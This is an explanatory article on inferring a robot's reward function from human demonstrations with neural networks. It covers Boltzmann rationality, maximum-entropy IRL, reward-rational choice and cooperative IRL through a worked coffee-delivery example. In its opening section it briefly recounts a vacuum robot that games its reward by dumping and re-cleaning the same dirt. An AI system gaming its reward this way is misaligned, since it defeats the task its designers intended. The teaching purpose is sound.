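# Inferring a Robot's Reward Function from Human Behaviour with Neural Networks

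## Reward functions, demonstrations and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores situations, or actions in those situations, by how well they serve a goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the rule and a machine searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores highly. In the inverse problem, a program starts with a record of behaviour and looks for scores that would explain it. In robotics, the record usually comes from people who drove the car, steered the arm or carried the object. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly used a neural network, called a reward network, to produce the scores.

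Some tasks have a known reward function, so there is no need to infer one. In chess, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Scrambling an egg has no such scores, and neither does driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found it hard to write down how a driver trades one aim off against another. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers who write a reward function by hand often spend a good deal of effort adjusting it until the best-scoring behaviour is the task they had in mind. Even a plausible reward can produce the wrong behaviour. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up.

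### A robot that carries coffee

In one example, a robot has to carry coffee from a kitchen to a desk by one of three equally long routes. Route A crosses a rug, route B crosses tiles, and route C goes through a narrow gap. Before the robot takes over, people make ten logged deliveries, 2 by route A, 7 by B and 1 by C.

The *state* is whatever one needs to know about the present to work out what can happen next. Here the carrier's position (kitchen, rug, tiles, gap or desk) is enough. Choosing the state is a modelling decision. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough in city traffic, but a racing team also has to model the engine and tyres. Similarly, if it matters whether the coffee goes cold, the state should include its temperature.

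An *action* is a choice open to the carrier in a state, such as "step onto the tiles". The *dynamics* are the rule for which state comes next. Every step succeeds on this floor, but on a wet floor the rule would give probabilities, because a wheel may slip. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory in which a person does the task or guides the robot through it. The simplest estimate of the human policy in the kitchen uses the frequencies in the log's ten demonstrations: 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C.

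Now add a reward function. The scores below are invented, and nobody has inferred them from the log. Reaching the desk earns 10, and each patch costs something. A delivery takes two steps, one onto the patch and one to the desk, and each step earns the score of the place it leads to. The *return* is the sum of these rewards along the trajectory, with later ones shrunk by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1:

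G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, route B returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

| Route | Patch | Deliveries in the log | Invented score of the patch | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rug | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| B | tiles | 7 | −1 | 8 |
| C | narrow gap | 1 | −4 | 5 |

States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical framework for this subject. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy either from these five components or by trying actions in the environment. The inverse problem is to infer an unknown reward from observed behaviour.

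### The problem as Russell, and then Ng and Russell, posed it

Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. One is given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Russell was interested in animals and people as well as machines, because a reward function could serve as a compact model of how they behave.

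Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the problem into Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms. The first two assume the whole policy is known. One handles a finite set of states with a separate reward for each, and the other handles a state space that may be infinite. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, so it suits a log like the one above. In every case, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell had to choose among them. They preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

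Their formulation assumes optimal behaviour, a strong assumption that fits the coffee log poorly. A person who always maximised the return in the table would take route B all ten times. An optimal person would mix routes only if all of them had exactly the same return, and the 7–2–1 split would then be an accident. Later methods mostly replace strict optimality with a model of noisy choice, in which better options are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be.

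### Rewards, policies, values and wishes

A policy describes what someone does, such as choosing tiles 70% of the time. The reward function is a proposed reason for that choice, and it can cover places and actions that never appear in the log.

A value function also assigns numbers to states, but each number is the return expected from that state onwards under a given policy. The rug, the tiles and the gap have rewards of −3, −1 and −4, but each has a value of 10 because it is one step from the desk. The kitchen has a value of 7.3 under the human policy (0.2 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 5) and 8 under the best one. Values depend on the dynamics as well as the policy. If the last stretch to the desk became slow or slippery, all of these values would fall while the reward stayed the same.

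The inferred reward may also differ from what the person wants. The person might hate for the robot to wake a colleague who naps beside the tiles on Fridays, but all ten deliveries took place on other days, so nobody could infer that wish from the log. A reward that scores only the present state and action cannot express a wish that depends on history, such as "take a different route from yesterday's", unless somebody adds yesterday's route to the state. An inferred reward is a model of a person's aims, based on a limited record and on assumptions about how aims lead to actions.

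### Copying the actions instead

A simpler way to use demonstrations is to copy the person's actions, without inferring a reward or assuming that the person is pursuing a goal. *Behavioural cloning* pairs each state in the log with the action the person took there, and fits a policy to these pairs as one would fit a classifier to labelled photographs. The engineer chooses a form for the policy, often a neural network, and a measure of how far its actions differ from the person's, then adjusts the policy to make that measure small.

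Behavioural cloning takes little computation and often works well enough, but its errors can compound. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the human path, where it has fewer relevant examples and makes a larger mistake, until it reaches states no demonstrator visited. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that steered a van, was an early system with this problem. Human drivers never stray far from the path, so their driving gave the network no examples of returning to it. One remedy, DAgger, lets the robot act, asks the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. Other methods have the robot estimate its own uncertainty and collect more demonstrations where it is high. Both approaches need an expert to be available during training, and both still produce a policy rather than a reward function.

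The usual argument for inferring the reward is that it can be optimised again when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of driving across a city. A policy cloned from an expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited, whereas a reward that favours fast roads with few stop signs also applies to streets nobody demonstrated. A reward can also apply to a different body, such as a wheeled robot learning from a person who walks.

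Suppose movers block route B and open a longer detour that crosses two stretches of tiles. The cloned policy still gives the blocked corridor a probability of 0.7 and has no entry for the detour. Under the reward in the table, the detour returns −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, compared with 6 for the rug and 5 for the gap, so a robot using that reward takes the detour, even though it appears in none of the ten demonstrations.

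That margin is small, though. If the inference had put the tiles at −1.2 instead of −1, the robot would have behaved identically in the old room, where B would still win by 7.8 to 6. In the new room, the detour would drop to 5.82 and the robot would cross the rug. Arora and Doshi's argument holds for the true reward, but an inferred reward transfers only to the extent that the data and assumptions have determined the parts of it that matter in the new situation.

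Economists have long relied on the same kind of transfer. They use a method called *dynamic discrete choice* to infer preferences from people's decisions over time. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car owners by Gillingham and colleagues (2022). Denmark's tax on new cars had been high for so long that the researchers could not predict the effect of a cut from past variation. Instead, they estimated owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated behaviour under others. In engineering, the survey's largest published case is Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

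Inferring a reward function takes more computation than behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly. Most inference methods have to work out repeatedly during training what behaviour each candidate reward would lead to, and each of those calculations is itself a reinforcement learning or planning problem. Cloning may well be the better choice when the robot will work in the same conditions as the demonstrator and an expert can supply any missing demonstrations.

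### From hand-chosen features to a network

Early methods kept the reward simple. An engineer lists *features*, measurable properties of a state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. For the coffee robot, the features might be "enters the rug", "enters the tiles", "enters the gap" and "reaches the desk", each equal to 1 or 0. The program has to infer only the four weights, which in this invented example are −3, −1, −4 and 10.

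Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return for given weights depends only on the average discounted total of each feature it collects. These averages are the policy's *feature expectations*. For the ten deliveries they are 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the last being one arrival discounted by one step. Multiplying each by its weight and adding the results gives 7.3, the same value for the kitchen as before.

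Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on this fact. If the robot's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the true weights form a vector of length at most 1, then the two policies' expected returns differ by at most ε. The bound holds because the difference in returns is the dot product of the weights and the difference in feature expectations. The robot can therefore do about as well as the expert without learning the expert's weights. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

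The list of features is often incomplete. Suppose people prefer route B because its corridor is well lit, but the list covers only types of floor. The fit will attribute their preference to the corridor's tiles. The mistake doesn't show in this room, but in a building where the tiled corridor is the dark one, the robot will head for it. Combinations of features are another difficulty. The gap may be harmless with a lidded flask and a bad idea with an open cup, but a weighted sum of "gap" and "open cup" gives the gap the same penalty in both cases. The engineer can add a feature for "gap with an open cup", but only if they think of it.

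A neural network does part of that job. It passes its input, which might be a position or a camera image, through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, for instance by setting negative values to zero. In a common design, the last layer is just a weighted sum, so the reward is still linear in the features computed by the earlier layers, but training shapes those features along with their weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) that, as training adjusts the connections, units in the middle of the network "come to represent important features of the task domain".

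Training needs a *loss*, a single number that is large when the network does badly. *Gradient descent* works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope in each weight and α for the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data. *Backpropagation* is the bookkeeping that makes this affordable. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input, reusing the results for each layer in the one before, and obtains all the slopes in one backward sweep that costs about as much as running the network.

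Usually, a neural network is trained on inputs labelled with the right answers, and the loss measures how far its outputs are from those answers. Demonstrations don't come labelled with the right rewards, such as −1 for the tiles. The loss therefore has to compare the observed behaviour with the behaviour expected under the network's current rewards, by measuring how probable the ten deliveries would be if people were pursuing those rewards. Calculating that probability requires a model of how people choose, and any error in the model carries over into the inferred reward.

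With a neural network, the engineer no longer has to name every relevant feature, but the method needs more data or well-chosen restrictions on the network, and it loses the guarantee that came with a fixed and correct list of features. Ten deliveries can provide some information about four weights, but a network that takes camera images as input has thousands or millions of weights and could fit the same log by responding to the clock on the kitchen wall.

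### Three kinds of data

The ten deliveries are *plain demonstrations*, meaning trajectories without annotations. They provide evidence about the reward only because people took these trajectories when they could have taken others.

*Labelled behaviour* is behaviour that a person has judged, for example by marking the better of two deliveries, scoring each one, or picking out the moments at which the task is complete. The behaviour can be poor, and can even be the robot's own, because the information is in the label. Some methods need only a few examples of success. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) describes MURAL, which infers a reward from a few user-provided examples of the desired outcome, taking into account how uncertain it is about each state. For the coffee robot, those examples could be a few photographs of a full cup on the desk.

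An *interaction log* records how people use, correct, interrupt and switch off a robot or similar system while it works. If the robot starts across the rug and someone steers it onto the tiles, the log records what the robot was doing, when the person intervened, and what they did instead. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a formal version in which an agent acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent acts worse than the person would have, the person is surprised and demonstrates the desired behaviour. The agent aims to keep the number of surprises small. Ordinary use produces this kind of data, but the data is uneven because people intervene only when they are watching and care enough to do so. An uncorrected trip across the rug may mean that the rug is fine or that nobody was watching.

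## The model of the human that turns behaviour into evidence

Seven of the ten coffee deliveries went over the tiles. People may like the tiles and usually choose what they like. They may dislike the tiles but usually fail to avoid them. Or they may not care about the floor and usually take route B out of habit. Each explanation combines a reward function with a rule for how a person with that reward behaves, and each can fit the log equally well. More deliveries would not show which is right, because someone who seeks out the tiles and someone who keeps failing to avoid them would leave the same record.

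An engineer therefore has to fix the rule before the log can provide any evidence about the reward. This rule is the *behaviour model*. For any candidate reward function, it gives the probability of each thing the person might do. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the *prior*, the plausibility of the reward before seeing the log. A reward becomes more plausible if the observed behaviour was more probable under it than under other rewards. Many methods leave out the prior and search for the reward that makes the behaviour most probable.

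### Perfect choice and noisy choice

The strictest behaviour model is perfect optimality, in which a person always takes a trajectory with the highest possible return. It can explain the mix of routes in the coffee log only if the routes are tied for the highest return, so the 7 to 1 preference for the tiles over the gap is not evidence that the tiles are better. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour.

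*Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its return:

P(option) = exp(β × return of the option) / sum of exp(β × return) over all options

The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimality.

Suppose the returns in the earlier table were instead 1 for route A, 2 for B and 0 for C. At β = 1, the exponentials would be 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities.

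| Route | Return | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 24% | 5% |
| B | 2 | 67% | 95% |
| C | 0 | 9% | 0.2% |

The log's split of 2, 7 and 1 is close to the β = 1 column. At β = 3 the same log would be about 84 times less probable, because three of the ten trips would be rare mistakes. The probabilities depend only on differences between returns, so adding 5 to all three returns would not change them.

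*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the exponential to Luce's choice axiom from psychology, which implies that people choose each option in proportion to its desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, the Boltzmann formula follows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives another derivation. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The distribution that assumes the least beyond this is the Boltzmann one, and a wider margin means a lower β.

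### Why β and the scale of the reward cannot be separated

In the formula, β and the return appear only as a product, so doubling every return and halving β leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. The model fits the coffee log best when β times the gap in return between B and A is ln(7/2), about 1.25, and β times the gap between B and C is ln 7, about 1.95. If β is 1, the gaps are 1.25 and 1.95, and if β is 3, they are 0.42 and 0.65. Even a much longer log would not show whether the person is careless with strong preferences or careful with mild ones.

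This is harmless if the robot only needs the best route, which is B either way. It matters when something else fixes the reward's scale, such as a prior that favours small rewards, or when the data mixes people or kinds of feedback with different levels of noise. If a novice and an expert share one reward and the engineer gives them the same β, the novice's mistakes will count as heavily as the expert's deliberate choices.

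Researchers have mostly chosen β without measuring it. Many leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and others fix a value by rule of thumb, according to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to supply β, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Estimating β requires a calibration reward that the experimenter already knows, because β is otherwise not identifiable, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Ghosal and colleagues give a person such a reward, ask for demonstrations or judgements that serve it, and find the β that makes the responses most probable. They used four calibration rewards, with five responses to each. The procedure assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal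 as with their own.

### The maximum-entropy model of trajectories

Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula by another path. They wanted a distribution over whole trajectories whose average feature counts match those in the demonstrations. Usually many distributions do, and some favour particular trajectories for no reason found in the data. So they chose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when all possibilities are equally likely. For a task in which every action has a certain outcome, the result is

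P(trajectory) = exp(return of the trajectory) / Z

where Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories. This is the Boltzmann model with trajectories as the options and β absorbed into the scale of the reward. In the kitchen, Z has three terms. Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to taxi routes in a Pittsburgh road network with over 300,000 road segments, where nobody could list every trajectory, so fitting the model depends on ways of calculating or approximating Z.

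One can also apply the Boltzmann formula to each action in turn, scoring an action by the return that follows if the person acts perfectly from then on. This action model can disagree with the trajectory model. Suppose a corridor splits in two, and one branch later splits again, so that three equally good routes lead to the desk. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives the unsplit branch a half and the other two routes a quarter each, because it divides the probability equally at each split. On the taxi data, the trajectory model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action model, a small but statistically significant difference.

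### When the outcome is partly luck

The trajectory formula has problems when actions have random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies exp(return) by the probability of each transition along the way, assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows how this can go wrong with the example of a risky shortcut, adapted here to an office. Suppose a dry route always returns 1, while a shortcut over a freshly mopped floor returns 2 half the time and −100 the other half, when the carrier falls. The shortcut's expected return is −49, so hardly anyone would take it.

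Under the approximate formula, the dry route has weight e¹ = 2.72, the successful crossing ½e² = 3.69, and the fall ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The model therefore predicts a successful crossing 58% of the time and almost no falls, although no one can choose to cross successfully without risking a fall. A robot using this formula would see people avoid the mopped floor and infer that they place little value on a successful crossing, when they are actually afraid of falling.

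Ziebart later replaced ordinary entropy with *causal entropy*, which counts only the uncertainty in the person's actions, given the state they are in when they act. It leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the environment, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". The resulting behaviour model has three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

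π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q scores an action, V scores a state, π is the person's policy, and E averages over the states s′ that may come next. The model now averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. Stepping onto the mopped floor scores −49, compared with 1 for the dry route, so its probability is about e⁻⁵⁰. When every action has only one possible outcome, causal entropy and ordinary entropy lead to the same model. In the corridor, V is higher by log 2 for the branch with two routes, so the person enters that branch with probability 2/3 and each route again has probability 1/3.

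### Reward-rational choice

Other behaviour can serve as evidence too. Jeon and colleagues describe it all as *reward-rational choice*, in which a person picks, more or less well, from a set of options. The engineer has to specify two things. The *choice set* C contains the options the person was choosing among. The *grounding* ψ maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because a push or a spoken instruction has no return of its own. The probability that the person picks option c is then

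P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summed over every c′ in C

where r gives the return of a trajectory. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average return.

| Behaviour | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have carried out | that trajectory |
| Comparison | the two trajectories shown to the person | that trajectory |
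| Correction | every push the person could have given the robot | the robot's planned trajectory, smoothly bent to pass through the new position |

When a person compares routes A and B, with returns of 1 and 2 and β = 1, they prefer B with probability e²/(e¹ + e²), or 73%. Route C does not affect this probability because it was not one of the options. A demonstration of B is also evidence that B has a higher return than C, but only if the person could have taken C. Switching the robot off can be modelled the same way, as a choice between letting it continue and having it stay where it is.

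If the observations are independent given the reward, a robot can combine demonstrations from training with corrections from later use by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the framework for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. It models a demonstration as a series of choices between actions. Ghosal and colleagues do the same, because a person cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes are random.

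For demonstrations and corrections, the engineer has to guess the choice set, and even how the engineer counts the options affects the result. If the engineer lists the left and right halves of the tiled corridor as separate routes, each with a return of 2, the predicted share of trips over the tiles at β = 1 rises from 67% to 80%.

Bobu and colleagues tested this effect on people. They showed participants a grid with an obstacle and equally short routes to its left and right, and 47.5% chose the left. A separate group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the left's share would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. They propose dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are. This correction predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%. Because the second group had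 only 37 people, the study is stronger evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for any exact replacement.

### What the model assumes about the person

When a robot applies the Boltzmann model to a log like the one from the kitchen, its inference depends on six assumptions about the people recorded there. A later section covers how much harm results when those assumptions are false.

The Boltzmann model assumes that the person pursues one fixed reward. A newcomer may try the rug, the tiles and the gap on their first three trips to find out which they prefer. Under the model, those trips are evidence of indifference, because Boltzmann rationality by itself describes an imperfect ability to maximise reward, not learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead gives the person an estimate of the reward that approaches the true one over time. The assumption also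 fails when a log pools the trips of one person who loves the rug with those of another who loves the tiles.

*The person knows the dynamics.* Someone who wrongly believes that the tiles are slippery will walk on the rug instead, and a robot that assumes their beliefs are accurate will infer that they like walking on rugs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) drops this assumption. Its method first fits the dynamics that the person seems to have in mind, which, as with β, requires observing them on tasks with known rewards. It then uses those dynamics to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

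*The person sees the relevant state.* Someone carrying a full tray may walk over a cable without noticing it, so their doing so is not evidence that cables are fine to walk on. People also pay more attention to some features than to others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a vector that describes how attention is spread across features. The method uses one vector for a person's initial demonstrations. It then directs the person's attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear, and uses another vector for the demonstrations that follow.

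The model assumes that the person considers the options the engineer put in the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Wording can cause a similar error, because people asked to demonstrate a task with a "goal" may consider only trajectories that end there, while the robot's choice set includes others that end elsewhere. The robot can detect a mismatch if the person picks something outside its choice set, but the log doesn't show when the person never thought of an option in the set.

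*The Boltzmann model assumes that people make fewer errors when the stakes are higher.* At β = 1, someone choosing between two routes takes the worse one 27% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and 0.7% of the time if they differ by 5. But someone who turns left out of habit does so regardless of the stakes, and a nervous person may spill coffee more often when it is hottest. One alternative is to assume a fixed probability of error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with people's judgements of language-model outputs, varies β to give less weight to judgements that are likely to be biased. For robots that learn from a few demonstrations, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models the choice of plan and its execution as separate Boltzmann choices, so that clumsy execution of a sensible plan isn't mistaken for a bad plan.

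One premise is that the person acts to get the task done and is not trying to teach. This suits a log of deliveries made before anyone considered buying a robot, but it is doubtful for demonstrations that people give on purpose.

### Teaching as well as doing

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as a robot passively watching a person who acts as an expert in isolation. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned the problem into a two-player game in which the person and the robot both act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, which stays fixed throughout the game. Because the robot's later actions affect the person's reward, the person has a reason to teach and the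 robot has a reason to learn.

In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ = 0.49, an expert acting in isolation makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the isolated expert does so only at exactly 0.5. Expert behaviour may therefore not be the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects it.

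People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had participants cross a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some participants only did the task, while others also showed it to a learner and earned a bonus for the learner's later score. The first group took efficient routes, whereas the showing group detoured through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth. A standard algorithm that modelled every participant as only doing the task still inferred the rewards better from the showing group.

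A robot that assumes a person is teaching it may become overconfident if the person is only doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a lawn. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed, but not whether walking on the grass is. If both are allowed, a *literal* person, who just does the task, uses them equally often, while a *pedagogic* person, who is teaching, always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone walk on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even though a literal person might have chosen the pavement when both were allowed.

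Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where the person and robot share a payoff, a robot that takes a teacher's behaviour literally does at least as well as one that treats a literal person as a teacher. The proof assumes only that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that a person who starts teaching a literal robot does no worse than before. On data from Ho and colleagues' experiment, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one with people told to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did.

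## Training a reward network when the robot's dynamics are known

Under the maximum-entropy model, each candidate reward gives the ten coffee deliveries a probability. Training a reward network means adjusting its weights to make that probability as high as possible. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) describes how to do this when the engineer knows the dynamics and can list the states, such as the cells of a floor plan. The method keeps the behaviour model of Ziebart and colleagues but computes the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of hand-chosen features.

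### One round of training

1. The network takes in the features of every state and outputs a reward for each.
2. *Soft value iteration* turns these rewards into a policy. The program sets V to 0 at the goal and to minus infinity everywhere else. It then applies the causal-entropy equations over and over, computing Q from the rewards and V, then V from Q, until V stops changing. The probability of each action is then exp(Q − V).
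3. The program propagates the policy through the dynamics. It places a probability of 1 on the start state, moves that probability forward one time step at a time, and adds up how much passes through each state. The total is the expected number of visits, E[μ(s)].
4. The program subtracts the expected visits from the average number of visits in the demonstrations, μ_D(s). Backpropagation carries this difference back through the network and adjusts the weights.

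The program raises the reward of states that people visited more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward of states they visited less often. The next round starts from the new rewards. Because steps 2 and 3 work through the states, the program never has to list the trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

### Where the error signal comes from

Let N_s(τ) be the number of times trajectory τ visits state s. Without a discount, the return R(τ) is the sum of N_s(τ) × r(s) over all states, and the log-probability of a demonstration is

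log P(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

Now raise r(s) slightly. The first term grows at the rate N_s(τ). For the second term, differentiating the sum inside the partition function gives

∂ log Z / ∂r(s) = (1/Z) Σ N_s(τ′) exp(R(τ′)) = Σ P(τ′) N_s(τ′) = E[μ(s)]

where both sums run over all possible trajectories τ′. Averaging over the demonstrations, and writing L for the average log-probability, gives

∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]

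The chain rule then extends this to the network's weights θ:

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

Backpropagation computes the last factor. Because L is a log-probability, training maximises it by gradient ascent, which is the same as gradient descent on −L. Wulfmeier and colleagues also penalise large weights. The program does not have to differentiate the planning step, however many sweeps it takes, because only the expected visits enter the formula.

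If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂r(s)/∂θ is the list of features in state s, and the gradient becomes observed minus expected feature counts. This is the original rule of Ziebart and colleagues, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses it.

### One step in the kitchen

Suppose for simplicity that the reward of each of the three patches of floor is a separate adjustable number that starts at 0, and that the step size is 1.

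| | A (rug) | B (tiles) | C (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share of trips | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Expected share with equal rewards | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Error signal, and reward after one step | −0.13 | +0.37 | −0.23 |
| Expected share after one step | 0.281 | 0.464 | 0.255 |
| New error signal | −0.08 | +0.24 | −0.15 |

The signals shrink with each round and reach zero when the expected shares match the log. The reward for the tiles is then 1.25 higher than for the rug and 1.95 higher than for the gap, the same differences that fitted the log best at β = 1 earlier. The desk's signal is always zero because every delivery ends there, so the observed and expected visits are both 1. The log therefore provides no evidence about how much people value arriving.

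In a network, the three rewards share weights. A positive signal for the tiles changes every weight that contributes to their reward, so it also raises the reward of other places with similar inputs. This lets the network score floors nobody has walked on, but it may also tie the reward to the wrong input, such as the corridor's lighting. A state that neither the people nor the current policy visits has a signal of zero, so its reward depends entirely on what the network has learned from other states.

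### Reward maps

Ground robots often represent their surroundings as a grid with several measurements per cell. A *fully convolutional network* turns this grid into a *reward map*, a grid of the same size with one reward per cell. Reversing the signs of the rewards gives a *cost map*.

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, a *filter*, at every position on the grid. With filters one cell wide, the reward of a cell depends only on that cell's own measurements. A 3 by 3 filter also includes the eight neighbours, and each further 3 by 3 layer widens the area by one cell on every side. The network can then learn to detect when a cell is close to a wall, so an engineer does not have to supply this as a feature. Because the same filters apply everywhere, the network needs no new weights for a new street. The error signals also form a grid, so one backward pass covers the whole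 map.

A reward map can express the order of a task, like other preferences that depend on history, only if the state records the stage reached. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learns these stages by asking a demonstrator to try sequences of subgoals. On navigation tasks with complicated orderings, it completed the tasks at least nine times as often as methods without this stage structure.

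### Two artificial worlds

Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested their method in simulation, where they knew the ground-truth reward. Their measure was the *expected value difference*. It compares the best policy for the ground-truth reward, π\*, with the best policy for the learned reward, π̂, and scores both by the ground truth:

EVD = E[true return | π\*] − E[true return | π̂]

An EVD of zero means that behaviour under the learned reward is as good as under the true reward. In the earlier example, the inferred reward puts the tiles at −1.2 instead of −1. Its EVD is 0 in the original room, but 0.2 once movers block route B, because the robot then crosses the rug for a true return of 6 instead of taking the detour for 6.2. Researchers therefore measure EVD on the training map and also on new maps, where the measurement is called the *transfer* test.

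*Objectworld*, an existing benchmark, is a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The robot can move in four directions or stay where it is. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within 3 cells of the first colour and within 2 of the second, a negative reward if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. Any other colours do not affect the reward. The learner receives the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each colour. It also receives demonstrations from a simulated expert that takes 30% of its actions at random.

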